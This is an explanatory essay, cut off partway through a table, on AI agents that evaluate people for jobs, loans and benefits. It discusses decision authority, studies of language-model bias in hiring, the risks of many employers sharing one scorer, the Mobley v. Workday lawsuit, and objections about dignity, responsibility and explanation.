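# Being Evaluated by AI Agents: People's Objections, Their Privacy, and the Gap Between Controlled Studies and Real Use

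## What it means for an AI agent to evaluate a person

An AI agent is a software system that works on a task over several steps. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. The agent evaluates a person when it gathers or weighs information about them to inform someone's decision, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or a benefit.

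It is hard to tell how people feel about being evaluated by AI, partly because "evaluated by AI" covers very different arrangements. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions (cited in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*). Yet when a recruitment firm in the Philippines let real applicants choose between a human interviewer and an AI one, 78% chose the AI (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025, *Voice AI in Firms*).

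### One interview, four roles

The Philippine firm PSG Global Solutions recruits customer service staff for large American and European companies. An applicant who passes a light first screening may receive a call from a voice agent named Anna AI. The agent immediately says that it is an AI, and it tells the applicant that a human recruiter will review the interview and make the hiring decision. Speech recognition software turns the applicant's words into text, a language model generates a reply, and a text-to-speech system reads it aloud.

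The agent follows the same interview guide as the firm's human recruiters, which covers up to 14 topics. It first asks where the applicant lives and whether they can commute and work changing shifts. It then covers career goals, experience and education, and ends with details of the job and the applicant's own questions. Follow-up questions depend on the answers. A full interview takes 10 to 20 minutes and produces a recording and a transcript. The applicant then takes a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviews all of this material, rates the interview on a three-point scale, writes a short justification and decides whether to make an offer.

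An evaluation has four parts: collecting information, scoring (turning the information into a rating), recommending what should happen to the person, and deciding. The AI agent conducted the whole interview but did only the first part, and the recruiter did the other three. The later version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel, 2026) accordingly classes such agents as "information-collection technologies".

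Other products divide the work differently. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI interviewer built by micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of the authors are affiliated. The software generates a list of skills and an interview plan from a job description. The candidate spends 30 to 40 minutes answering adaptive questions, with a short coding task for technical roles. A language model then rates each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior", and the report also includes an overall score from 0 to 100. A recruiter reads the report alongside the résumé and recommends a shortlist, and a hiring manager interviews those candidates and decides who passes.

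In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) object to a single "AI match score" because it may be an estimate of whether a person meets the requirements, a prediction of whether they would reply if contacted, or a recommendation to interview them. Each of these uses different inputs, and mistakes in each harm people in different ways.

### Who has the last word

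Wang and colleagues, who asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hypothetical hiring systems, distinguish three levels of decision authority:

- the AI decides alone;
- the AI screens applicants, and a human decides among those who pass;
- the AI makes suggestions, and a human decides.

The Philippine arrangement falls outside this scale, since its agent suggests nothing.

When an AI system screens job applications, it alone decides the outcome for the applicants it rejects, even if a human later reviews the others. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the usual process in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026): the employer's system scores the application, and a score below a set threshold may lead to rejection before a recruiter can look at it. The ICO's guidance on *Automated decision-making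 and profiling for recruitment and selection* treats shortlisting, recommending for interview and rejecting as decisions in their own right, separate from the final offer.

A harder example is a manager who approves every recommendation the AI makes about applicants. The manager formally makes each decision, but the approval rate alone does not show whether that is true in practice, because a manager might read each file carefully and agree each time. A better test is whether the manager would have noticed a bad recommendation and been willing and able to overrule it.

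A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies something close to this test. An employer's tool marks candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager their full answers. The manager was trained to review every score but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions. The manager may still be exercising real judgement over the green candidates, so the tool can have different levels of decision authority over two applicants for the same job.

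Employers often fail to see this. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions. Most of them had told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, according to *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding suggests a common problem but does not establish how many employers have it.

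Interviews with recruiters suggest how the misperception arises. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who already used generative AI. One of them, describing the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved, said "I can almost blindly move those 15%" to the next interview. She also said "I still feel I'm in control", because she bore the responsibility and the bot only did what she told it to do. *Resume-ing Control* interprets this to mean that she was responsible for decisions she no longer controlled and had not noticed the difference, which seems right.

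AI can also influence an evaluation much earlier. Surati and colleagues found recruiters using AI to write job requirements, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and then to summarise what candidates had said. A manager who decides from a summary relies on the software's description of the candidates. One recruiter said that hardly anyone goes back to the transcripts, and Aka and colleagues also report that recruiters mostly leave the link to the video and transcript unopened.

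European law has faced the same blurring in credit. The German company SCHUFA sells scores that predict, among other things, whether someone will repay a loan, while banks make the loans. In a December 2023 judgment, which it summarised in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the scoring is itself an automated individual decision in so far as banks give the score a determining role. The Court relied on the German court's account of how banks behave, and Verfassungsblog (2023) highlights the finding that they draw "strongly" on the score. On this view, a product's role depends on how buyers use it, even if the seller calls it decision support.

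### What an agent adds to a scoring formula

A credit score of this kind is a probability calculated from existing records, without talking to the person. An interviewing agent collects new information by getting the person to talk. Because it chooses follow-up questions during the interview, an applicant's early answers can change what they are asked later.

Some agents also keep their conclusions and use them later. The usual reference point is the generative agent, which Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Generative Agents*. They filled a simulated small town with 25 characters, run on a now long-outdated version of ChatGPT, to see whether the characters would behave believably, not to evaluate anyone. They built three components around the language model.

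The *memory stream* is a time-stamped list, in plain sentences, of everything the agent has observed. The list soon grows too long to feed to the model whole, so a retrieval function ranks the entries:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Park and colleagues scaled each term from 0 to 1 and set all three weights to 1. The recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for every simulated hour since the agent last retrieved the memory, so after a week without retrieval it is still about 43% of its original value, before scaling. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when it stores the memory (tidying a room got a 2, asking a crush on a date an 8). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The agent can therefore retrieve an old remark whenever the conversation turns to a related subject.

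*Reflection* turns entries into general statements. Once the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the model receives the latest 100 entries and generates three questions about the people in them. The system retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model writes its conclusions, citing the entries that support them. For example, it concluded that a character named Klaus Mueller was dedicated to his research on gentrification from entries recording that he was writing a research paper and reading about gentrification. The system stores these conclusions in the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. *Planning* then uses the conclusions to draw up a course of action and revises it as things happen.

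Suppose an agent of this design interviews an applicant for warehouse work over two calls. On the first call, she asks twice about shift times and mentions that she left her last job after four months. The agent stores both facts and, during reflection, infers from them that she is "unlikely to accept irregular hours". She never said this, but it can affect the questions the agent asks her on the second call. A recruiter who followed the pointers could trace the inference back to her actual words.

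The two hiring systems described above are more constrained than this. The Philippine agent keeps to the recruiters' guide, and micro1 applies the same evaluation approach to every candidate for a given role. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) covers research systems with fewer constraints, including agents that plan their own evaluations, remember earlier ones and write scoring rubrics as they go. Most of these agents judge the output of other AI systems, so the survey is much better evidence of what engineers can build than of what employers use. But an agent that wrote its rubric during the interview could, unlike a fixed formula, hold two applicants for the same job to different standards.

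### Subject, user and observer

When an AI agent evaluates a job applicant, its user is usually the recruiter or employer, who chooses the tool, sets its criteria and reads its report. The applicant talks to the agent, but as the *decision subject*, the person who is evaluated and bears the consequences. A chatbot user who dislikes an answer can rephrase the question, ignore the answer or switch to another product, but a decision subject can do none of this without the employer's agreement.

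An *observer* gives an opinion on someone else's evaluation. Wang and colleagues note that the main choice experiments comparing human and algorithmic decision-makers used observers, and they cite research showing that the targets of a decision react differently. Their own respondents fall between the two, because they were looking for work and said which system they would prefer to be evaluated by, but no job depended on their answers.

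### What makes a setting high-stakes

An evaluation affects a person's life or livelihood more when a wrong or unwelcome result does them serious harm, is hard to undo, leaves them without an alternative, or keeps recurring. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists similar criteria for the European Commission to weigh when it considers adding a use of AI to the Act's high-risk category. They include the intensity of the harm, whether people can reasonably opt out, the imbalance of power between them and whoever deploys the system, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome.

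The SCHUFA judgments show why reversibility matters separately from the size of the loss. Germany's public insolvency register deletes the record of a person's discharge from remaining debts after six months, but credit agencies had kept it for three years and counted it against the person. The Court of Justice found the longer retention unlawful because the discharge is meant to let people re-enter economic life.

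Repetition is the feature people most easily overlook, because one rejection for an entry-level job can look trivial. Suppose an applicant has an even chance with each of ten employers. The probability that all ten reject the applicant is one in 1,024 if they judge independently, but one in two if they all apply the same cut-off to the same score. Real employers fall between these extremes, but shared evaluation is already common in outsourced recruitment. During Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, for example, PSG was filling posts for 43 client accounts, and its recruiters first judged whether an applicant was good enough, then looked for a matching vacancy.

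### Where it happens at the end of 2026

Hiring has the clearest figures. Wang and colleagues cite surveys of American human resources professionals in which the share of organisations using AI for HR tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, though interviewing agents are only part of that use. Stenlund (2026), in *Chattbot gör jobbintervjun*, a Swedish news report from July, describes American companies that once used AI for first interviews only in mass recruitment for shops and factories, and now also use it for many office jobs below management level.

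The SCHUFA ruling on credit concerned a statistical score produced without any conversation, but its reasoning would also apply to an agent whose report a bank treated as decisive. In 2024, Nevada contracted for a Google tool that recommends to human referees how to rule on unemployment appeals. The AI Act, adopted the same year, classifies as high-risk the systems that judge creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, decide school and university admissions, mark students' work or triage emergency patients. Lawmakers included these education and health uses because of the stakes, and the list does not show how many schools or hospitals use agents for such work.

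## Objections based on error and bias

The most familiar objection to evaluation by an AI agent is that it gets people wrong. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

- the agent misjudges some of the people it evaluates;
- its mistakes fall more heavily on some people than on others, or are hard to correct;
- nobody should have to bear a serious loss because of mistakes like these.

This is an *error-based objection*, meaning that it would lose its force if the AI made no more mistakes than a good human evaluator. Whether it succeeds depends largely on evidence about the AI and the people who would otherwise do the judging.

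### How often AI systems misjudge applicants

Even recent models make many mistakes when they screen CVs. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, on 1,759 pairs of a CV and a job description, each already labelled for whether the candidate fitted the job. The models rated every CV on seven criteria, such as required skills and seniority, and a formula turned the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The researchers set each model's passing score using a separate group of jobs. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 54% of the fitting candidates and let through 28% of the others. GPT-6 Luna missed a little over 40% of the fitting candidates.

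A lower cut-off would miss fewer good candidates but admit more unsuitable ones, and no cut-off would work well here. Given one fitting and one unfitting pair chosen at random, GPT-6.1 Sol scores the fitting pair higher only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, which describe fit on paper rather than later performance.

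The models' scores also varied between runs. Ul Haq and colleagues scored 572 unchanged CVs seven times and compared each run's top five for a job with the top five by average score. In a typical run, 18% of the top five by average score were missing from the run's top five with GPT-6.1 Sol, and 30% with GPT-6 Luna, partly because many candidates tied at the cut-off. A candidate near the cut-off could therefore lose an interview because of which run the employer happened to use.

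An interviewing agent may do better than this because it can ask about gaps in a CV. But Zhao and Wei coded 40 representative works on recruitment AI, and none established that a system could safely make final hiring decisions alone.

### Whom the mistakes fall on

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, tested what else affects a model's assessment of a person. They asked five OpenAI and Google models five questions: how far they would trust a senior manager, how much they would lend a friend starting a business, how much they would donate to a friend's charity, how many days they would travel with a trip instructor, and how many hours they would leave a child with a babysitter. The descriptions presented the person as high or low in competence, benevolence (concern for others) and integrity, and varied the person's gender, religion (Christian,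 Jewish or Muslim) and age (20, 40 or 60). Each model answered each question 12 times for each of the 144 combinations, for a total of 43,200 runs. About 1,000 people recruited online answered the same questions.

The models responded sensibly to the three traits. In the loan scenario, each extra point on GPT-5's five-point rating of a person's competence was associated with a loan about $16,500 larger. But the models also responded to who the person was. The table gives the change in the recommended loan, in dollars, after allowing for the three trait ratings. An asterisk marks results too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

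| | Man, not woman | Aged 60, not 20 | Muslim, not Christian | Jewish, not Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +5,415 | +23,155 | −6,156 | +3,017* |
| GPT-4o mini | +2,676 | +16,626 | −4,955 | +1,749 |
| o3-mini | +7,302 | +34,683 | −554* | +13,860 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | +1,912 | +10,788 | −275* | +2,619 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +7,684 | +14,517 | +925* | +13,094 |
| Human participants | −4,270* | −4,174* | +3,746* | +4,518* |

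In GPT-5's recommendations, being 60 instead of 20 had the same effect as 1.4 more points of competence. The age effect might be defensible as a guess about experience, but the effects of gender and religion are hard to defend in a similar way.

Lerman and Dover's data show that the models had systematic biases, and that these depended on the question. GPT-5 recommended smaller loans for Muslims than for Christians but larger donations, and demographics barely affected its assessments of the manager. The data don't establish Lerman and Dover's further conclusion that the models were more biased than the people. Each model gave about 1,700 answers per scenario while the human participants gave about 200, and the human answers on loans varied much more, so the study could easily have missed a human bias of several thousand dollars. In the donation scenario, the estimated effects of gender and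 age were larger for the human participants than for GPT-5, though too noisy to mean much.

Those models are old, and later audits of hiring had different results for race and gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in their names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names, and most of them favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender.

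In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) forced six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to choose between equally qualified candidates. All six tended to pick whoever came first in the prompt. Once the researchers averaged out the effect of order, the models leaned towards the candidate from the disadvantaged group. Ul Haq and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of gender, ethnicity or region of origin on the scores or ranks that the two GPT-6 models gave. With GPT-6.1 Sol, adding one of these details to a CV pushed 4% to 15% of candidates off the shortlist, less than the 18% that changed when the CVs were unaltered. Because the results vary this much on their own, a small bias could still go undetected.

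The findings on age are less reassuring. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten downloadable models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten. The loan scenario showed the opposite pattern, with every model favouring older people.

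Removing names from applications does not solve the problem either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that still mentioned languages, hobbies and activities. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages and gender from the hobbies, and résumés with cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did systematically better than those with cues associated with Malay and Indian women. Asking the models to explain their reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias, and made it worse in some models.

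The claim that AI screeners favour White men is out of date for many models, at least when a name is the only cue. But their judgements still depend on things that should not matter. The direction of the bias changes with the model, the task and the wording, so an employer cannot learn much about its own system from someone else's audit.

All of these decisions were simulated. The best source on real ones is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses about 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a statistical model, not a language model, decided whether to recommend them.

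American regulators look for *adverse impact*, which occurs when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics passed this test, recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received roughly a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. An acceptable average can therefore hide large disparities in particular jobs. These disparities do not prove that the system misjudged anyone, because the data do not show how rejected applicants would have performed.

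An inaccurate result could persist because Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days. An applicant who played badly once, perhaps because of a poor connection or a headache, could have that result count in applications to other employers for most of a year.

### When many employers use the same scorer

Every selection method makes mistakes, so not every wrong rejection can be an injustice. The loss becomes serious when several employers reject a person because of the same mistake, which can happen when they share a score.

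In a hypothetical case, a scorer wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and a qualified person applies to ten employers. Employers who share a scorer also share its criteria and cut-off in this example, so it gives the person the same result each time.

| How the ten employers score applicants | Chance that all ten wrongly reject this person |
|---|---|
| Ten scorers with independent errors | 0.2¹⁰, about 1 in 10 million |
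| Five independent scorers, two employers each | 0.2⁵, about 1 in 3,100 |
| Two independent scorers, five employers each | 0.2², or 1 in 25 |
| One scorer for all ten | 0.2, or 1 in 5 |

The average number of wrong rejections is two per person in every row, so sharing a scorer changes only who receives them. If 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers that share one scorer, 200 people receive all 2,000 wrong rejections and the other 800 receive none. With ten independent scorers, about 890 people receive at least one, but almost certainly nobody receives ten. Most people need only one job, so being rejected by every employer is much worse than being rejected by two. The shared scorer therefore does more harm, even though the total number of wrong rejections is the same.

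Even a small overlap in scorers' errors can greatly increase the chance that every employer rejects the same qualified applicant. Suppose ten employers each use a different scorer, and 2% of qualified applicants have an unusual background that leads every scorer to reject them. For the other qualified applicants, the scorers make errors independently at a rate of about 18.4%, so each scorer's overall error rate is 20%. The correlation between any two scorers' errors is then only about 0.08. But the chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant is about 2%, roughly 200,000 times higher than if all their errors were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the applicants with the unusual background.

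Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman gave this worry a philosophical basis in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argued that an arbitrary decision is not usually of special moral concern in itself, but becomes so when the same algorithm, or several built on the same data, exclude a person from a broad range of opportunities. On this view, variety among employers' methods has some value even if it doesn't improve the average decision.

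Creel also worked on the pymetrics study, which tested whether such exclusion happens. Forty-two of the company's models served more than one employer, so an applicant rejected by one employer was automatically rejected by any other that used the same model. Among people who applied to four positions, the system rejected 10% from all four, the research team told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). At the average rejection rate of about 42%, independent decisions would give roughly 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, the system rejected 4% from all ten, which is also more than chance would predict.

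Any competent evaluator would produce some of this, because weak applicants get rejected repeatedly. In reply, Bommasani and colleagues reran the company's models on every applicant for every position and found that each applicant would have passed at least one. They also examined an earlier field experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, and found that the rejections were consistent with independent decisions. This second comparison probably understates how often human recruiters rejected the same people, because researchers design fictitious applicants to be plausible candidates. Real applicants differ widely in ability, and independent recruiters would often agree about the weakest.

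Bone and colleagues measured how often ten language models all passed over the same applicant in favour of a rival. Post-training raised the rate from 5.6% to 17.3%, and for the post-trained models it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the applicant's combination of race, gender and age. Much of the increase in agreement seems to come from the models getting better at matching skills and degrees to the job. Better models may therefore not solve the problem, since models that improve in the same way also come to reject the same people. When those rejections are correct, though, the objection is no longer about error.

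The inconsistency that Ul Haq and colleagues found has a small benefit, since a model whose answers vary from day to day is less likely to reject the same person everywhere. Across the seven runs, GPT-6.1 Sol's verdict on whether a candidate fitted the job differed from its usual verdict only 1.7% of the time. Randomness mainly changes the results of people near the edge of a shortlist, and someone the model badly misjudges will probably get the same result again.

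### Mobley v. Workday

A major legal test of these arguments is still under way in a federal court in San Francisco. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to thousands of organisations. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters.

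The plaintiffs say that the tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case continue on a theory of *disparate impact*, which concerns neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that she later also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there.

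In May 2025 the court provisionally let people with age claims join as a "collective", and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring their wider claims as a class action. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

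Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's two filings. The dispute concerns three features, none of which interviews anyone. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says each customer chooses whether to switch the features on, configures them and decides whom to reject.

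As with SCHUFA's credit scores, the strength of that defence depends on how heavily customers rely on the results. The point about configuration is stronger, because employers who set up the tools differently do not all use the same scorer, so one employer's mistake need not recur at the next. Two companies built the three features using different data, which also makes an error common to all three less likely.

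Workday also says applicants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because more than nine in ten applications would have ended without an offer anyway. By the plaintiffs' figures, Workday's software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, and customers made about 27 million job offers. A useful comparison would need rejection rates for similar applicants with and without the features.

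The company's strongest argument against the collective may be that "there is no evidence" that the AI features ever scored the overwhelming majority of its members. This could well defeat many of their claims. It also shows how hard such mistakes are to correct, because applicants who cannot find out whether software scored them cannot point out its errors.

### Human evaluators make mistakes too

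Defenders of AI evaluation reply, with good evidence, that rejecting it would leave people with human evaluators, who are also biased and inconsistent. Gao and colleagues take their human benchmark from the experiment with 83,000 applications, in which firms called back applicants with White names 1.6 percentage points more often than similar applicants with Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by more than that, but no later model in their audit significantly favoured them.

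Lerman and Dover's human participants also distinguished less sharply between a person's qualities than the models did. In the loan scenario, participants' ratings of benevolence and integrity had a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.48 for GPT-5's ratings, which suggests that participants formed one overall impression of whether someone was a good person. In real hiring data, AI interview scores have predicted applicants' later employment better than recruiters' scores did.

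This reply works against people who reject AI only because it makes mistakes or has biases. If the alternative is a recruiter who makes more mistakes or is more biased, people who care only about accuracy should prefer the AI. The reply does not support every AI system, however. An employer would need evidence that its own system does better than its own recruiters at the job in question, and a model that misses half of the suitable candidates might not.

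The reply is a weaker answer to the objection about shared errors. Bone and colleagues note that discrimination by human employers varied greatly from firm to firm, so a person who met prejudice at one could hope for better treatment at another. A single AI system used by many employers could be less biased on average than those firms and still leave more people rejected everywhere they apply. Employers could reduce this risk by using different systems or by having recruiters review a random sample of the applicants the software rejects.

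It is unclear whether an AI system's mistakes are easier to correct than a recruiter's. Researchers can run a model on thousands of altered résumés, measure its bias and test a remedy, which nobody can do with a recruiter. But outsiders need access to the system to do this, and independent researchers got the pymetrics data only because the company agreed to share them. With a recruiter, an applicant can at least see who is conducting the interview and try to clear up a misunderstanding on the spot.

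A lower error rate also helps some people at the expense of others. Suppose recruiters wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants, an AI system wrongly rejects 20%, and their mistakes are independent. Switching to the AI would help the 24% of qualified applicants whom only the recruiters would reject, and harm the 14% whom only the AI would reject. Applicants who do not know which group they belong to have good reason to choose the AI, provided that a more accurate decision is all they are owed.

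## Objections that would remain if the AI were accurate

Suppose an AI agent interviews job applicants and always reaches the verdict that a wise and fair panel of people would have reached after the same interview. If it rejects a woman who applied to run a hospital's reception desk, she cannot complain that it misjudged her or was biased, because the panel would have rejected her too.

Any complaint she still has is an *accuracy-independent objection*, one that would remain even if the AI's judgements were correct. She might say that the agent treated her as a type of person, that nobody took responsibility for rejecting her, that nobody gave her reasons she could understand, or that nobody who could have responded listened to her. No real agent is this accurate, but the example is useful because some complaints that seem to be about dignity turn out to be about error, and these lose their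 force once she learns that the panel would have agreed with the agent.

### Being treated as a type

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, found that to some people "the very idea" of an algorithm making an important decision from past data seemed unfair. The law professor Aziz Huq quotes this finding in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020).

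The argument is that decision-makers owe each person a judgement of that person's own case, but a model's verdict is based on what was true of others who resemble the person in some respects. On this view, even a correct verdict is not a judgement of the applicant herself. The philosopher Christine Susienka writes in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me".

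Huq traces the first premise to Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a similar idea in 2006, when it overturned a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane.

The second premise is much weaker, because people also judge by generalising. A recruiter who thinks that five years on a hospital ward prepares someone for a reception desk is relying on what was true of other people. Huq adds that designers can build an algorithm to consider any reasonably available information. A 20-minute interview with an AI agent about an applicant's work collects far more information about her than a recruiter gets from skimming her CV.

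Huq finds more force in a narrower version of the objection, which he takes from the philosopher Martin Smith. In the example, a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend believes it because she walks past and sees it. Both beliefs may be true, but only the friend would have believed something different if the screen had been another colour.

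Huq thinks this difference matters when a decision assigns blame for something in the past, because a penalty that does not depend on what people did cannot deter them. He thinks it matters much less for predictions, and hiring is mostly prediction. The imaginary agent also passes Smith's test, because it would have accepted the applicant if she had given answers that would have convinced the panel.

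Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan have proposed a related protection, a *right to be an exception* to a data-driven rule. Even an accurate rule fits some people badly, so they argue that a decision-maker should check that someone is not one of those people before applying the rule to her, and should take more care when the possible harm is greater. Most of their argument concerns error, since an exception is a person for whom the rule gives the wrong result, and the imaginary agent never gives wrong results.

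The duty to take care does not depend entirely on results. A doctor who prescribes the right drug without reading the patient's notes has still done something wrong. If an applicant complains that nobody took care over her case, her objection is less about accuracy statistics than about who made the decision.

### Nobody who owns the decision

Susienka's main argument is about this. It builds on a 1977 article by the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who described *recognition respect* as the respect that people deserve simply because they are moral agents. Her argument has four steps:

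- Some decision-makers have duties to the particular person they decide about, as a doctor has to a patient or a judge to a defendant.
- When a decision will change that person's life, respect requires someone who understands what it means for that life to endorse it as their own. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight".
- An AI system cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share the human vulnerability that makes compassion possible.
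- Leaving the decision to an AI system therefore denies the person respect, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

Susienka's objection about responsibility applies even when an AI system makes no mistakes, unlike the more familiar worry that nobody will answer for the mistakes it does make. On her view, a judge who reads out a sentence calculated by software is reporting a result and has not judged anyone.

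She thinks decision-makers lose something too. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence must ask whether the law is right to demand it, and a society that automates sentencing gives its members fewer occasions to ask. Something similar could happen in hiring, where a recruiter who has to turn down several impressive applicants for lack of a degree may begin to doubt that the job needs one.

Susienka answers two objections. The first is that AI agents are becoming more capable, so they may eventually be able to take moral responsibility themselves. She accepts that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but sees no sign that they are getting closer to taking that responsibility. Even an AI system that could do so would lack the existing relationship between a doctor and a patient. The second objection is that a human could check and sign each decision. She doubts that reviewers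 under pressure to be efficient would often disagree with the system. They might instead become what the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

A harder objection is that human decision-makers often give no thought to the people they judge. The manager in the ICO's case study glanced at the candidates marked red and rejected them without considering what rejection would mean for each of them. Huq makes the same point about courts and welfare offices, where an official may rank a person within minutes. He adds that having a powerful stranger examine one's failings can itself be humiliating.

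Susienka could reply that people still have a duty when they neglect it, and that the careless manager wronged those candidates because he could have done better. That seems right, but it gives an applicant no reason to prefer a careless manager to a careful system. The argument supports human decisions only where the human will pay attention.

The argument also applies better to some settings than others. Susienka writes mainly about doctors, judges and citizens, and suggests that the decisions most in need of protection concern liberty, health and relationships. A recruiter usually has no previous relationship with an applicant, and one who rejects 200 people for a single post can hardly think for long about each. The argument is stronger when a caseworker stops the benefits of a family she has dealt with for years, or a manager dismisses an employee.

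Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment might reasonably prefer an AI judge. She argues that something of value is lost even then. Because her claim is modest, it holds up better than the complaint about types in the example of the perfectly accurate agent.

### Reasons a person can understand

Reasons can help a rejected applicant see that the decision was not arbitrary, challenge it, and learn what to change before she applies elsewhere. They do this reliably only if they are the reasons that actually produced the decision. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the legal scholar Courtney Cox (2026) calls an explanation *aligned* when the considerations that justify the decision also led to it.

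Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because of her accent but tells her that she lacks experience. Even if she does lack experience, gaining some will not help her if she applies again, and someone else with equally little experience may get the job.

The argument's next premise is that modern AI systems cannot give aligned explanations. Cox describes two obstacles, drawn from the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas. A model may be *inscrutable*, with so many interacting rules that nobody can follow them, or *nonintuitive*, so that people can see which pattern it relies on but not why that pattern should matter. Software that explains a complex model usually builds a simpler model of it, so the explanation is only an approximation. A language model can also write a fluent paragraph about why it rejected someone, but that paragraph is newly generated text and does not record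 how the model reached its decision.

The final premise is that people can give aligned explanations, so people should make the decisions that require them.

This objection would partly remain even if the AI were perfectly accurate. An applicant who learns that a wise panel would have agreed knows that the decision was right, but not why. Huq challenges the objection's premise, pointing out that governments often act without giving reasons. Police officers stop people in the street, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear cases, usually without explaining why. He also argues that an algorithm does embody reasons, which its designers supplied when they chose what it should predict and from what information.

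His first point shows that people tolerate unexplained decisions, not that they should. His second point helps the applicant very little, because she cannot learn what was wrong with her answers from the designers' reasons for measuring "communication skills".

Cox argues against the final premise. She considers judges because they have to explain their decisions in writing, and asks what a conscientious judge should do under *normative uncertainty*, when the judge may know all the facts but is still unsure what a judge ought to do.

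In her invented case, a woman named Turner sees an empty self-driving car heading for a crowded junction. She hacks the car to make it swerve, and it hits a cyclist named Primo, who sues her. The judge is equally drawn to two theories of how to decide the case. Under one, Primo should win because nobody may use another person's body merely as a means of saving others. Under the other, Turner should win because public necessity is a complete defence. Under each theory, the opposite ruling is obviously wrong, and the stakes are the same under both.

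| | If the first theory is correct (50%) | If the second theory is correct (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for Primo | Right | Obviously wrong |
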